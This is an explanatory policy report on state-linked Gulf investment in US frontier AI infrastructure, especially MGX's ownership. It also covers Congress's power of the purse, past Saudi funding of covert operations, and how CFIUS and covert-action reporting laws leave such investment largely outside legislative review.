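# Gulf sovereign wealth in frontier AI infrastructure, and what legislatures can review

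## The Gulf funds, and why a legislature's control of money matters

A sovereign fund is an investment fund that a state owns or directs. The large Persian Gulf funds were built with oil and gas income, and for decades they bought mostly bonds, property and shares in established companies. Since about 2024, funds and companies linked to the governments of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have also become major funders of artificial intelligence in the United States and allied countries. They buy stakes in the companies that develop the most capable models, usually called frontier AI, and help pay for the data centres where those models run.

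Private financing of AI is lawful and ordinary, and foreign money has helped to build American industry since the railways. This case differs from most because the investors answer to foreign rulers and the technology has obvious military and intelligence uses. A government would normally have to ask a legislature before spending comparable sums on the same thing, but these investors don't have to.

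### Why AI developers need outside money

Developers pay for compute (the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI models) long before customers pay them back. Google and Microsoft can cover much of that bill with profits from older businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no such businesses. Gulf News reported in the autumn of 2026 that OpenAI had taken in a record $10 billion in one quarter but that its operating loss had still widened. *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, 卜's Chinese-language account of Bloomberg's reporting, puts the cost of training large models and building the data centres and chip infrastructure behind them in the tens of billions of dollars, which pushes developers to seek ever larger pools of capital.

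AI companies raised $416.6 billion between January and the start of July 2026, according to figures from the data firm Dealroom reported in Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI together raised most of that money, and the total was nearly double that for all of 2025. It doesn't measure yearly spending on data centres, because some of the money goes on salaries and research, and the count leaves out what the largest cloud companies spend from their own cash. It is still a fair guide to how much developers need from outsiders, few of whom can invest on that scale.

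### The investors

MGX, an AI investment firm in Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of the UAE's seven emirates, is the most important of these funds for this report. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) traces the idea for the firm to 2023, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT, and gives its target as more than $100 billion in assets. A government body, the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, set it up in March 2024, according to Middle East AI News' *MGX closes near-$50 billion raise for AI bets*. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs both the council and MGX. By November 2026 MGX had backed three competing developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026).

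MGX's two founding partners were Mubadala, a sovereign fund in the ordinary sense, and G42. Mubadala's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment*, a disclosure under a voluntary code for sovereign funds, describes a company created by a 2017 Abu Dhabi law and wholly owned and supervised by the emirate's government. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) gives Mubadala's size as $385 billion. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, another of the president's brothers, became Mubadala's chairman in 2023. Its chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, is also vice-chairman of MGX.

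G42 is harder to classify. The AI and cloud computing company started in 2018 under Royal Group, Sheikh Tahnoon's own business group. Mubadala bought a stake in 2020, and the American private equity firm Silver Lake invested $800 million in 2021, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42 too. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* lists the other directors, including Mubadala's chief executive, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and Silver Lake's co-chief executive Egon Durban. Another director, Jassem Al Zaabi, was chairman of Abu Dhabi's finance department when Silver Lake announced its investment.

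There is less doubt that the Saudi money belongs to the state. The Saudi state owns the Public Investment Fund (PIF), and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs it. In May 2025 he launched Humain, a PIF company that builds data centres and develops AI models, and he chairs that too. Later that year the state oil company Aramco agreed in outline to take a minority stake in Humain, which would give the company two state-controlled owners.

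Qatar and Kuwait play smaller parts. Their state-owned funds are the Qatar Investment Authority and the Kuwait Investment Authority. The Kuwaiti fund, which dates back to 1953, has joined the AI Infrastructure Partnership, a data-centre investment venture whose founders include MGX, Microsoft and the American asset manager BlackRock.

### Tracing who owns MGX

Press accounts disagree about what MGX is. Ya Libnan calls it a sovereign wealth fund, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* calls it state-owned. *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (Nagraj, 2026) uses the looser term "AI investment firm". Dina finds MGX closer to a global asset manager than to a traditional Gulf sovereign fund. Records of its ownership and main fund suggest that each description is partly right.

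The best evidence is a form that MGX filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. Firms that manage private funds and do business in the United States often have to file a Form ADV, which names their main owners. MGX files as an "exempt reporting adviser", a category with lighter duties than full registration. Ithildin's *MGX Fund Management Limited* sets out the contents of the form dated 22 July 2025. Ithildin is an anonymous website and much of its commentary is speculation, so the details below are worth only as much as its copying of the form. By its account, two chains of companies meet in a holding company called MGX Group Holding 1:

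- The government of Abu Dhabi owns Mubadala, which owns Mamoura Diversified Global Holding, which owns MIC Industrial Investment 2, which owns a share of MGX Group Holding 1.
- Group 42 Holding, the parent company of G42, owns most of GX Investments, which owns the other share of MGX Group Holding 1.

MGX Group Holding 1 then owns at least 75% of MGX Fund Management Limited, the company that makes the investment decisions.

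Firms report ownership stakes on Form ADV in bands rather than exact percentages. Ithildin puts both the Mubadala side and the G42 side in the 50% to 75% band. Both entries can be correct only if each side holds exactly 50%.

The state's interest in the holding company is larger than an even split implies, because Mubadala's stake in G42 gives the government a second, indirect share. If Mubadala owned a fifth of G42, for example, the state's combined share of the holding company would be almost 60%. The real figure is unknown, because G42 rarely discloses the terms on which investors buy into it. MGX also asked the SEC to keep some of the ownership information in its filing confidential. Microsoft and Silver Lake are minority shareholders in G42, so they probably own a small indirect share of MGX's manager too.

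G42's own ownership is even less certain. A separate page on Ithildin traces it through Royal Group to Sheikh Tahnoon personally. That fits the company's known origins, but it is an unconfirmed lead. If it is right, MGX's manager is half owned by a government and half by a company whose largest owner is a member of the ruling family who also holds the country's top security post.

MGX and G42 overlap even more in their directors than in their shareholdings. Ithildin names five MGX directors, and all five also appear on the Abu Dhabi Media Office's list of G42 board members. The two groups also own businesses together. G42 is the majority shareholder of Khazna, one of the region's largest data-centre operators, and MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders* reports that MGX and Silver Lake hold minority stakes.

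None of this shows that MGX invests on orders from the security services. A fund chaired by a national security adviser can still pick its investments for profit, and MGX's paper gains suggest that profit is at least part of its aim. But because the same few people run the government council, the sovereign fund, the family company and the investment firm, an outsider cannot tell from the documents which role they were acting in when they made a given decision. "State-linked" is therefore a safer description of MGX than either "state-owned" or "private".

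A fund manager's owners do not necessarily own the money it invests. MGX's main fund, MGX Fund I, is a limited partnership, in which limited partners supply the money and a general partner decides how to invest it. *MGX Fund ILP*, a register entry from ADGM, the financial free zone where MGX has its office, dates the fund to May 2024. According to the July 2025 filing, as Ithildin reproduces it, the fund had $1.43 billion in gross assets and four owners, none of them American, and parties related to MGX held 84%.

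A year later, the fund closed with $49 billion in commitments, which are promises of money that the manager can call on later. Nagraj reports interest from investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, and Dina lists other sovereign funds and pension funds among them. In June 2026, the fund notified the SEC that it was relying on an exemption from the rules for investment companies, according to Pipeline Road's *MGX Fund I LP Files Section 3(c)(7) Exemption Notice* (2026). That exemption covers funds that take money only from very wealthy or institutional investors. A Canadian teachers' pension fund, for example, could now invest alongside Abu Dhabi's oil money, but Abu Dhabi would still make the decisions.

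### The power of the purse

Governments cannot normally raise and spend money in this way. Under the US Constitution, no money can leave the Treasury without an appropriation, a law in which the legislature permits the government to spend money for a stated purpose. Most democracies have some version of this rule, which is known as the power of the purse.

If an American department wanted to build a large computing centre for AI, it would put the project in its budget request and explain in writing the centre's purpose and cost. Committees of Congress could question the officials in charge. Both houses would then have to pass a bill to fund the centre, and the president would have to sign it.

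Legislators gain information from this process, because officials who want money have to explain themselves. They also gain a veto, since they can stop a new program by doing nothing. And they can attach conditions, such as forbidding some use of the centre or holding back half the money until they receive a report.

Two other laws protect Congress's control of money. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend more than Congress has appropriated. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires officials who receive money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury. An agency therefore cannot accept money from a foreign ruler and spend it on its own project without special permission from Congress.

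In practice the control is looser than this suggests. Congress often votes on hundreds of billions of dollars in a single bill, so a member who objects to one item has to accept it or vote against the whole bill. Only a few committees see the details of secret programs, but even these programs need appropriations, and some legislators have to know what the money is for.

A private investor needs no such vote. To raise $49 billion, MGX had to persuade its investors. A company may need planning permission and a grid connection to build a data centre, and may need an export licence to ship advanced chips abroad, but local authorities and the executive branch make those decisions.

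No elected body in the Gulf provides this oversight either. The UAE's Federal National Council can advise on federal laws but not block them, and Saudi Arabia's king appoints every member of its Consultative Assembly. Kuwait's elected parliament had real power over legislation until the emir suspended it in May 2024.

### Approving, reviewing, being notified and investigating

Public argument about Gulf investment often treats any contact between a deal and Congress as "oversight". The word covers four quite different powers.

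Approving means that an action cannot go ahead without consent, and an appropriation is the clearest case. Reviewing means that an official body examines a deal and can block it or set terms. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an executive-branch body chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investment. No member of Congress has a vote on it, and it can review only some kinds of deal. Being notified means learning of a decision, often after someone else has made it. Investigating means gathering facts on one's own initiative, through hearings, demands for documents and, if necessary, subpoenas. An investigation can embarrass people and lead to new laws, but it does not by itself stop a transaction.

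A dispute from early 2026 shows the gaps between them. On 31 January the Wall Street Journal reported that an investment vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had bought nearly half of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, shortly before Donald Trump's second inauguration. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee website, senators asked the Treasury to confirm that CFIUS would examine the deal, and said they expected a briefing. They had to ask the executive because they had no power to carry out the review themselves. In another letter on the same site, Democratic senators asked for hearings, but the Republicans, as the majority party, controlled the committee calendar.

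A minority can still publish what it finds, as it did in two Senate inquiries that came after the Gulf money had moved. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* sets out their case on the World Liberty deal and on later policy decisions that favoured the UAE. A Senate subcommittee began an inquiry in June 2023 into PIF's push into American golf. It ended in a minority staff report, announced in the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations Releases Final Minority Staff Report*.

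Foreign sovereign money can pay for AI capacity that no legislature has approved, because a private data centre doesn't need a vote of Congress. The question is harder when a government uses that capacity. An agency that rents time in a privately financed data centre still needs Congress to appropriate money for the rent, but by then the data centre has been built, and legislators have had no chance to refuse it or attach conditions to it. Where there is no vote, how far a government could come to depend on such capacity, or steer what gets built, depends on what reviews, notices and investigations can do.

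## Saudi money for other governments' secret and strategic programs, 1970s to 2010s

American agencies can't freely spend a foreign ruler's money, but the ruler can sometimes pay an operation's costs directly. Saudi Arabia helped pay for American covert operations in at least four countries between the 1980s and the 2010s. It also belonged to a group of intelligence services that ran operations in Africa in the 1970s. A defector and several journalists have also accused it of financing nuclear weapons programs in Pakistan and Iraq.

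These cases bear on Congress's power of the purse in different ways. In Afghanistan and Syria, Saudi money added to programs that Congress was already funding. In Nicaragua, it replaced money that Congress had refused. The nuclear programs belonged to other states, so Congress never had a vote on them. The evidence also varies. For Nicaragua it includes sworn testimony and official documents, but for Iraq it is little more than one man's account.

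### Replacing money that Congress had refused

Congress tightened its control of the CIA in the mid-1970s, as reporters and congressional investigators exposed assassination plots and spying on Americans. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974 required the president to approve each covert operation and report it to Congress. Another law soon cut off covert aid to the American-backed factions in Angola's civil war.

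In 1976 the intelligence services of France, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Morocco and Iran formed the Safari Club, a secret alliance against communist influence in Africa. In its best-known operation, the next year, French aircraft carried Moroccan soldiers to Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, to help President Mobutu Sese Seko fight off an invasion from Angola. The Irish Times' *Saudi Arabia, the CIA and the arming of Syrian rebels*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation by Mazzetti and Apuzzo (2016), credits the Saudis with organising the club, while other accounts credit the French intelligence chief, Alexandre de Marenches.

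Historians usually describe Saudi Arabia as the club's paymaster, but no reliable public figure exists for how much it paid, and how the money moved is unclear. The club's purpose is clearer from a 2002 speech, quoted by The Irish Times, in which Prince Turki al-Faisal, a former head of Saudi intelligence, said the club had helped to protect the world while the United States was unable to.

The club's members had their own reasons to oppose Soviet allies in Africa, and no public evidence shows that American officials directed them. These are reasons not to rely too heavily on Turki's description, which makes the club sound like a substitute for the CIA. Some American officials probably knew about the club, since Kamal Adham, who signed its charter for Saudi Arabia, worked closely with George H. W. Bush, the CIA director in 1976. No public record shows that anyone told Congress.

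The payments to the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, are much better documented. Congress had capped American aid to them at $24 million for fiscal 1984, and by May the money had run out. Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, then secured a pledge of $1 million a month from the Saudi ambassador, Prince Bandar bin Sultan. The congressional investigating committees disguised the donor as "Country 2" in their report, *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), but the prosecutor, Lawrence Walsh, named Saudi Arabia in the Office of Independent Counsel's *Iran/contra*. McFarlane gave the ambassador an index card with a bank account number, and the money went through an account in the Cayman Islands. *Iran-Contra Affair* records that the rebels faced no immediate crisis when Congress banned American support for their war in October 1984,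 because the Saudi pledge had already covered them. The Saudis doubled their payments in February 1985 and gave $32 million in all, according to The Irish Times. The committees' findings, on the American Presidency Project website, put the total that the White House secretly raised from other countries at $34 million, so nearly all of it was Saudi. McFarlane testified that the money was a gift he had not asked for, but he also recalled the White House making clear that the Saudis would gain favour by helping. The intelligence committees did not learn of the payments until 1987, and in 1985 McFarlane lied in letters to two House chairmen who had asked about his staff's work for the Contras. The payments themselves are not in serious doubt, although other officials disputed McFarlane's account of whom he had told, and Bandar refused to testify.

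### Adding to programs that Congress had approved

The CIA's support for the Afghan resistance was far larger. After the Soviet invasion of December 1979, the agency armed the mujahideen rebels with money that Congress appropriated in the secret part of the budget. The Irish Times puts the American share at hundreds of millions of dollars a year and reports that Saudi Arabia matched it dollar for dollar. At that rate, the Saudi contribution would have passed $1 billion within a few years.

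The Saudi money went into a Swiss bank account that the CIA ran. Because Islam forbids usury, the CIA had the bank pay no interest on the deposits, according to journalist George Crile's history of the program, cited by The Irish Times. Pakistan's intelligence service handled most of the dealings with the rebels and gave out the weapons. The Saudis wanted the Soviet army out of Afghanistan and wanted closer ties with Washington.

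A few members of Congress knew a good deal about the program, and some of them pressed the CIA to spend more. Because the Saudis matched American funds, the rebels could expect $200 million if Congress added $100 million. Congress therefore had some influence over the size of the whole program, but it could attach binding conditions only to the American half, and the Saudis were not obliged to stop paying if Congress did. No complete accounts are public. The evidence is mostly the recollections of people involved, who broadly agree about the match.

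Saudi Arabia also helped finance CIA operations in Angola in the 1980s, when the United States was backing rebels against a Soviet-allied government. The size and route of these payments are unclear. A former senior intelligence officer said in a report carried by The Irish Times that the Saudis "were buying good will" at the CIA more than pursuing any interest of their own in Angola. Congress repealed its ban on covert aid there in 1985, so whether the Saudi money replaced American funds or added to them depends on when the Saudis paid it.

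The 1991 Gulf War shows that Congress can control foreign contributions if it wants to. Foreign contributors paid a large part of the cost of the American campaign to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, with Saudi Arabia and Kuwait each giving about $16 billion in cash, fuel and other support. In 1990 Congress had created the Defense Cooperation Account at the Treasury to receive cash from allies, and the Pentagon could spend that money only as Congress appropriated it.

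The Syrian program returned to the older, secret arrangement. In the spring of 2013, President Obama authorised the CIA to arm Syrian rebels in a program code-named Timber Sycamore. Saudi Arabia supplied money and weapons, including anti-tank missiles, while the CIA led the training from a base in Jordan. Qatar, Jordan and Turkey also contributed. American officials have never disclosed how much Saudi Arabia gave, but it was by far the largest foreign contributor. The Irish Times cites estimates of several billion dollars for the whole program.

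Saudi Arabia and Qatar had been arming the Syrian rebels for more than a year before Obama acted. The CIA had helped the Saudis arrange some of their purchases, including a large deal in Croatia in 2012, but it did not yet have permission to supply weapons itself. Late that year its director, David Petraeus, scolded Gulf intelligence officials for sending in arms without coordinating with one another or with the CIA. Obama joined the effort partly to get control of it. The American program that Saudi money helped fund had therefore grown out of an existing Gulf program.

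The Saudis had financed earlier CIA missions without conditions, but this time they wanted what Bruce Riedel, a former CIA analyst, called "a seat at the table", and a say in what was discussed there. American officials worried that some of the groups Gulf states had supported in 2012 might have links to al-Qaeda. A partner that pays much of the bill is harder to overrule when there is disagreement about which groups to support.

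Congressional committees tried several times to cut the program's funding or change how the CIA vetted fighters, without success, according to Small Wars Journal (2025). Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was among those who questioned why the CIA needed Saudi money, a former official told Mazzetti and Apuzzo. Their account rests on interviews with about half a dozen American officials and on sources from several Gulf countries, most of them anonymous. It is good evidence that the Saudis paid, though it doesn't reliably establish the amount.

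### The claims about nuclear weapons

Saudi Arabia certainly gave Pakistan and Iraq large amounts of money while they were trying to build nuclear weapons. It is disputed whether Saudi Arabia meant the money for the weapons, and whether it expected any weapons in return.

Pakistan began its weapons program in 1972 and looked to the Arab world for financial help. Saudi Arabia became one of its main benefactors and supplied oil on very easy terms after Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests brought on American sanctions. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier who wrote a history of the program, has said that Saudi generosity helped keep it going. This is plausible, since oil that Pakistan did not have to pay for freed money for the rest of its budget.

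Some journalists and former officials go further, alleging that Saudi Arabia financed the program directly and gained the right to obtain Pakistani warheads if Iran built a bomb. Both governments deny any such arrangement. Since 1988, Saudi Arabia has been a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Estimates of the alleged payments vary widely, and no public contract or payment record settles the matter.

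The allegation about Iraq is more specific but less well supported. In 1994 Mohammed al-Khilewi, a Saudi diplomat at the United Nations who was seeking asylum in the United States, said his government had given Iraq's nuclear program up to $5 billion in the years before the 1991 Gulf War. He said Iraq had promised to share the weapons in return. Saudi officials denied it. Khilewi said he had taken thousands of documents with him, but no document proving the payments has become public.

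Saudi Arabia lent Iraq tens of billions of dollars during the 1980–1988 Iran-Iraq war, and some of that money may have gone to Iraq's nuclear program without any agreement to fund it. That is enough to explain why the story seemed credible, but it is not evidence of a deal over nuclear weapons.

No elected legislature is known to have approved payments for either program. Saudi Arabia had no national assembly in the 1980s, not even an appointed one. The US Congress could cut American aid to Pakistan over its nuclear work, and eventually did, but it had no right to be told about payments between foreign governments. Even if every allegation were true, neither country would be an example of an American president getting around Congress.

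### The 1989 fight over bargains with other countries

The payments to the Contras did raise that problem, and Reagan's advisers saw it. At a White House meeting on 25 June 1984, Secretary of State George Shultz passed on a warning from the president's chief of staff that it could be an "impeachable offense" if the government acted as a conduit for other countries' money. William Casey, the CIA director, replied that other countries could lawfully give directly to the Contras. McFarlane did not mention that he already had the Saudi pledge.

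The next day, Attorney General William French Smith told Casey that he saw no legal difficulty in discussing the matter with other governments, as long as they spent their own money and did not expect the United States to repay them. *Iran-Contra Affair* contains the record of the meeting. The Saudi payments could be arranged to meet both conditions.

The ban Congress passed in October, the second and strictest of the Boland Amendments, did not clearly close this gap. It applied to funds "available to" the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities". Money that went from Riyadh to a rebel leader's account was arguably never available to an American agency. John Poindexter and Oliver North, two of the officials involved, also argued that the ban did not apply to the National Security Council staff, the White House office where they worked. McFarlane,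 their former superior, testified that it did, and that he had understood Congress to oppose raising any money for the Contras.

In July 1989 the Senate voted 57 to 42 for a broader ban, written by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. It was meant to stop presidents from seeking other countries' help for groups or governments that Congress had barred from receiving American aid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes Aid Limits on President*. Two versions of the idea reached the president that November.

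Section 109 of a State Department bill would have barred officials from using American funds or facilities to help a foreign government give money to a third party, if the purpose was to further activities for which US law prohibited American aid. Anyone who knowingly broke it could have gone to prison for up to five years. But it would have applied only where the law prohibiting the aid expressly referred to section 109, so Congress would have had to invoke it case by case.

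The other was section 582 of the annual foreign-aid bill. Its original text barred using that year's aid money to further any military or foreign policy activity "contrary to United States law", or to ask foreign governments or private individuals to pay for such an activity.

President George H. W. Bush, who had attended the June 1984 meeting as vice-president, vetoed both bills. In his message on the aid bill, he argued that the Constitution lets a president talk freely with foreign governments and encourage them to act in America's interest (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1989). In his message on section 109, he noted that the law banned American aid to communist countries, but that his administration welcomed help from others for those that were reforming. He objected that a diplomat who encouraged such help could face a criminal investigation if Congress ever applied section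 109 to that ban (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1989).

The example was fair, although the requirement for an express reference would have let Congress avoid it. The harder problem was that enforcing a ban on asking requires proof that somebody asked. McFarlane insisted that he had not solicited the Saudi money. He said he had only told the ambassador that the administration would almost inevitably lose the vote in Congress, and the ambassador had made an offer.

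Congress rewrote section 582 within two days, and Bush signed it on 21 November 1989. The final text, in the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 101-167* (1989), dropped the ban on asking. It prohibited only giving American aid "in exchange for" an action that US law expressly forbade American officials to carry out themselves. The following April, Justice Department lawyers set out how little this covered, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Prohibitions and Penalties Under Section 582* (1990). On their reading, officials broke the law only if all of these things were true:

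- The money was foreign aid, or credit or guarantees for arms sales, from that year's act.
- Both sides agreed, in speech or in writing, that the recipient would get the money only if it carried out the forbidden action.
- US law specifically prohibited the United States from carrying out that action.
- The recipient actually did it.

The restriction carried no criminal penalty and covered only fiscal 1990, so it would lapse unless Congress renewed it. The section also protected officials' freedom to express their views to anyone on any subject.

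Bush narrowed the section further when he signed the law, saying that it would not apply where a law merely limited funding for an action instead of expressly prohibiting it (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1989). The Boland Amendment was worded as a limit on funding, so on Bush's reading, a law that Congress passed in response to the Contra affair would not have covered the ban that officials had evaded in that affair.

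It would not have stopped the Saudi payments, because Saudi Arabia used its own money and was not relying on American aid. Honduras, where most of the Contras had their camps, was a closer fit. The Office of Independent Counsel found that in February 1985 Reagan approved a plan to speed up aid to the Honduran government if it let the camps stay and allowed weapons through. Even there, prosecutors or legislators would have needed to show an explicit agreement, and governments can usually reach an understanding without one.

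### The 1991 rule on disclosure

Congress had more success with the law on covert action, where it sought information instead of trying to ban the bargain. Its first attempt, a 1990 intelligence bill, did not become law. The bill defined covert action to include any request to a foreign government or private citizen to carry out a covert action for the United States. It would have required the president to approve such a request formally and, in most cases, report it to Congress beforehand.

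The Senate Intelligence Committee said the administration had indicated that Bush would sign the bill, but he let it die. In his memorandum (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990), he objected that nobody could tell which conversations would count as requests, and that foreign governments might stop discussing some subjects. But he said he had ordered that notices to Congress state whether a foreign government would take a significant part in an operation.

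The 1991 law turned that promise into a statutory duty and left out the language on requests. Bush welcomed the omission in his signing statement, published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1991). The rule is still in force in section 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. Before a covert action begins, the president must sign a finding, a document stating that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must specify whether the government expects to use any outside party, including a foreign government, to "fund or otherwise participate in any significant way" in the action.

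The clause requires a finding to disclose whether there will be outside funding, but not to name the funder, the amount or the bank. The intelligence committees can ask for those details, and agencies must generally hand over what they have, with an exception for especially sensitive sources and methods. Obama's finding on Syria should therefore have told the committees that other governments would help to pay, and Wyden's question suggests that at least some members knew.

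The committees normally receive a finding before the operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight congressional leaders, or may delay notice, provided that he informs the committees "in a timely fashion". Reagan's Justice Department had claimed in 1986 that this phrase gave the president almost unlimited discretion over timing. The negotiators who settled the final text rejected that view in their conference report (U.S. House of Representatives, 1991) and took the phrase to mean within a few days. Bush had told the committees that he expected to give notice beforehand in almost all cases, and within a few days in the rest. But he also claimed a constitutional power to wait longer, and the negotiators conceded that they could not settle that claim. In 2010 Congress added a requirement to give the other committee members a general description when only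 the leaders see the finding.

The committees may know about an operation, but the 1991 act stated that a president does not need their approval to begin it. They can respond by cutting the next year's funding, which is a serious threat only when Congress is paying for the operation.

The rules on spending are stricter. An intelligence agency may not use any funds available to it, appropriated or not, for an activity that Congress has refused to fund. It can spend money that Congress did not appropriate only on activities that it reports to Congress under agreed procedures. These rules would probably apply today to an account like the Swiss one for Afghanistan, because the CIA controlled it, but it is much less clear that they would apply to money that a foreign government paid directly to a rebel group.

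The law would now almost certainly cover another Contra operation if White House staff ran it, because the definition of covert action applies to every part of the US government, not just the intelligence agencies. North's network of private companies would also count as an outside party acting for the United States. It is unclear whether the law applies when an official drops a hint, a foreign government pays, and Americans do nothing more. Bush took the omission of the language on requests to mean that a request alone is not covert action. But the negotiators wrote that the new definition was not meant to exclude anything previously understood to be covert action, which leaves room for the opposite argument.

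### Why commercial investment falls outside these laws

None of these rules was written with investment in mind. Covert action means US government activity intended to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. If a Saudi fund openly buys shares in an American company or pays for a building in Texas, the activity is the fund's and takes place in the United States. It requires no presidential finding, and the intelligence committees have no right under these laws to be told about it, even if the building is an AI data centre.

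The answer would change if the government secretly used the company for an operation abroad, because the president would then have to sign a finding. If the fund was helping to pay for the operation, the finding would have to disclose the fund's role. An agency that used the company only to gather intelligence would not need a finding, because the definition of covert action excludes intelligence gathering, but it would still have to keep the committees informed. In both cases the duty to report depends on what the government does, so it may not begin until years after the investor has paid for the building.

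An ordinary investment also falls outside these laws when officials encourage it. A president can ask a foreign ruler to invest in American industry and offer something in return. Section 582 would not normally apply even if Congress had kept it in force, because it covered only foreign aid and arms credits given in exchange for acts that American officials could not lawfully carry out themselves. Investing in a company is not normally such an act, and permission to buy advanced American technology is neither aid nor an arms credit.

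## The Dubai ports dispute of 2006 and what CFIUS must tell Congress

Foreign investment made openly can still come before CFIUS, which was created largely in response to investment of oil money. After oil prices rose steeply in 1973 and 1974, members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, bought large amounts of American shares and bonds, and some people suspected political motives. President Ford set up CFIUS by executive order in 1975. The Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* cites a Treasury memorandum that said the aim was to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions" on foreign investment.

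From 1975 to 1988, CFIUS could study a foreign purchase but not stop it, and it met only ten times between 1975 and 1980. In 1988, when Japanese companies were buying American manufacturers, the Exon-Florio amendment let the president prohibit a foreign takeover if there was credible evidence that the buyer might take action that threatened national security and if other laws were inadequate to deal with the threat. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress deliberately kept its own role small to keep politics out of business deals as far as possible. The amendment did not mention CFIUS, but President Reagan delegated the reviews to it and kept the final decision.

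A 1992 amendment sponsored by Senator Robert Byrd required a full investigation if a foreign government controlled the buyer and the purchase could affect national security. In 2006 Congress and the executive branch disagreed about how to interpret this requirement.

### The Dubai Ports World deal

Dubai Ports World (DP World) belongs to the government of Dubai, Abu Dhabi's neighbour in the UAE. In late 2005 it set out to buy P&O, a British company that ran terminals at six American ports. PBS's *Senate Holds Hearings on Dubai Port Deal* gives the price as $6.8 billion. DP World would have run the terminals without owning the ports, while the Coast Guard and the customs service would have stayed in charge of security.

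Robert Kimmitt, the deputy Treasury secretary, had to defend the review to the Senate. *Testimony of Robert M. Kimmitt, Deputy Secretary U.S. Department of the Treasury* dates the companies' first informal approach to 17 October 2005. Intelligence officials delivered a threat assessment on 5 December, and the companies filed formally on 16 December. CFIUS approved the deal on 17 January 2006, after officials had spent nearly 90 days on it. The Department of Homeland Security had also obtained commitments on port security that Baker (2006), an assistant secretary there, described as binding.

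Newspapers had covered the bid since October, but few politicians paid attention until February. Members of both parties were then angry that nobody had told them about the deal before or after its approval, according to a report at the time by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and other security threats. Some objections concerned the UAE itself. Senator Carl Levin pointed out that the 9/11 Commission had called the country both a valued ally against terrorism and a persistent problem. Gordon England, the deputy defense secretary, replied that it hosted more American warships than any other foreign country.

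Other objections were about the review. FreightWaves' *DHS officials defend review of Dubai port operator* describes a Coast Guard intelligence report that had raised security concerns weeks before the approval. Officials answered that the Coast Guard had signed off on the deal. Many members also believed that the Byrd amendment required a 45-day investigation because Dubai's government owned the buyer. CFIUS officials agreed that the deal met the first of the amendment's two conditions, but said it did not meet the second because they had concluded during the initial 30-day review that it could not affect national security. On that reading, officials had to investigate a state-owned buyer only if they already had security concerns. Kimmitt told Byrd that they had "a difference of opinion" about his amendment, according to the record of a U.S. Senate hearing.

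Kimmitt also had to explain why CFIUS had not told Congress about the deal. Government Executive's *Administration officials say port takeover underwent rigorous review* (2006) quotes him as saying that CFIUS could answer questions but "cannot initiate a briefing on a pending decision". This was a cautious reading of the law. The confidentiality rule barred CFIUS from publishing what companies had filed, but Kimmitt testified a week later that it did not prevent CFIUS from sharing information with Congress. The larger problem was that CFIUS rarely had a duty to share anything. The president was supposed to inform Congress of his decision when a case reached him, but only 12 of the 1,604 deals CFIUS had reviewed since 1988 had done so. Congress had last received a report in September 2003.

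On 26 February DP World announced that it would file again and ask for the 45-day investigation. This calmed the dispute briefly, but on 8 March the House Appropriations Committee voted 62 to 2 to add a ban on the takeover to an emergency spending bill for the war in Iraq and hurricane relief. The next day DP World promised to transfer the terminals to an American owner. In December it announced that it would sell them to a unit of the insurance group AIG, which had no experience of running ports.

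Congress had no vote in the review, so its members turned to their power over spending. The threat of a ban was enough to make DP World give up the American terminals, so Congress never had to pass one. But the threat came after weeks of front-page coverage, and the terminals were a small part of what DP World was buying, which made them easier to give up. Legislators could not count on either condition in a less famous deal.

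### The 2007 Act

Members introduced more than 25 bills on foreign investment that year. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Reform of National Security Reviews of Foreign Direct Investments Act* (2006) justified one of them by citing confusion over the Byrd amendment and concern that the law did not give Congress enough information. The bill, which did not become law, would have required a written report to every committee with jurisdiction over any aspect of the deal within five days of each completed investigation. It would also have ordered an inquiry into the Treasury's failure to send Congress required reports.

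The next Congress passed the Foreign Investment and National Security Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 26 July 2007. The Senate had adopted it by unanimous consent and the House by 370 votes to 45. The act established CFIUS in statute for the first time and gave the director of national intelligence a formal role in its work. It also made an investigation the default for any deal that could give a foreign government control of an American business.

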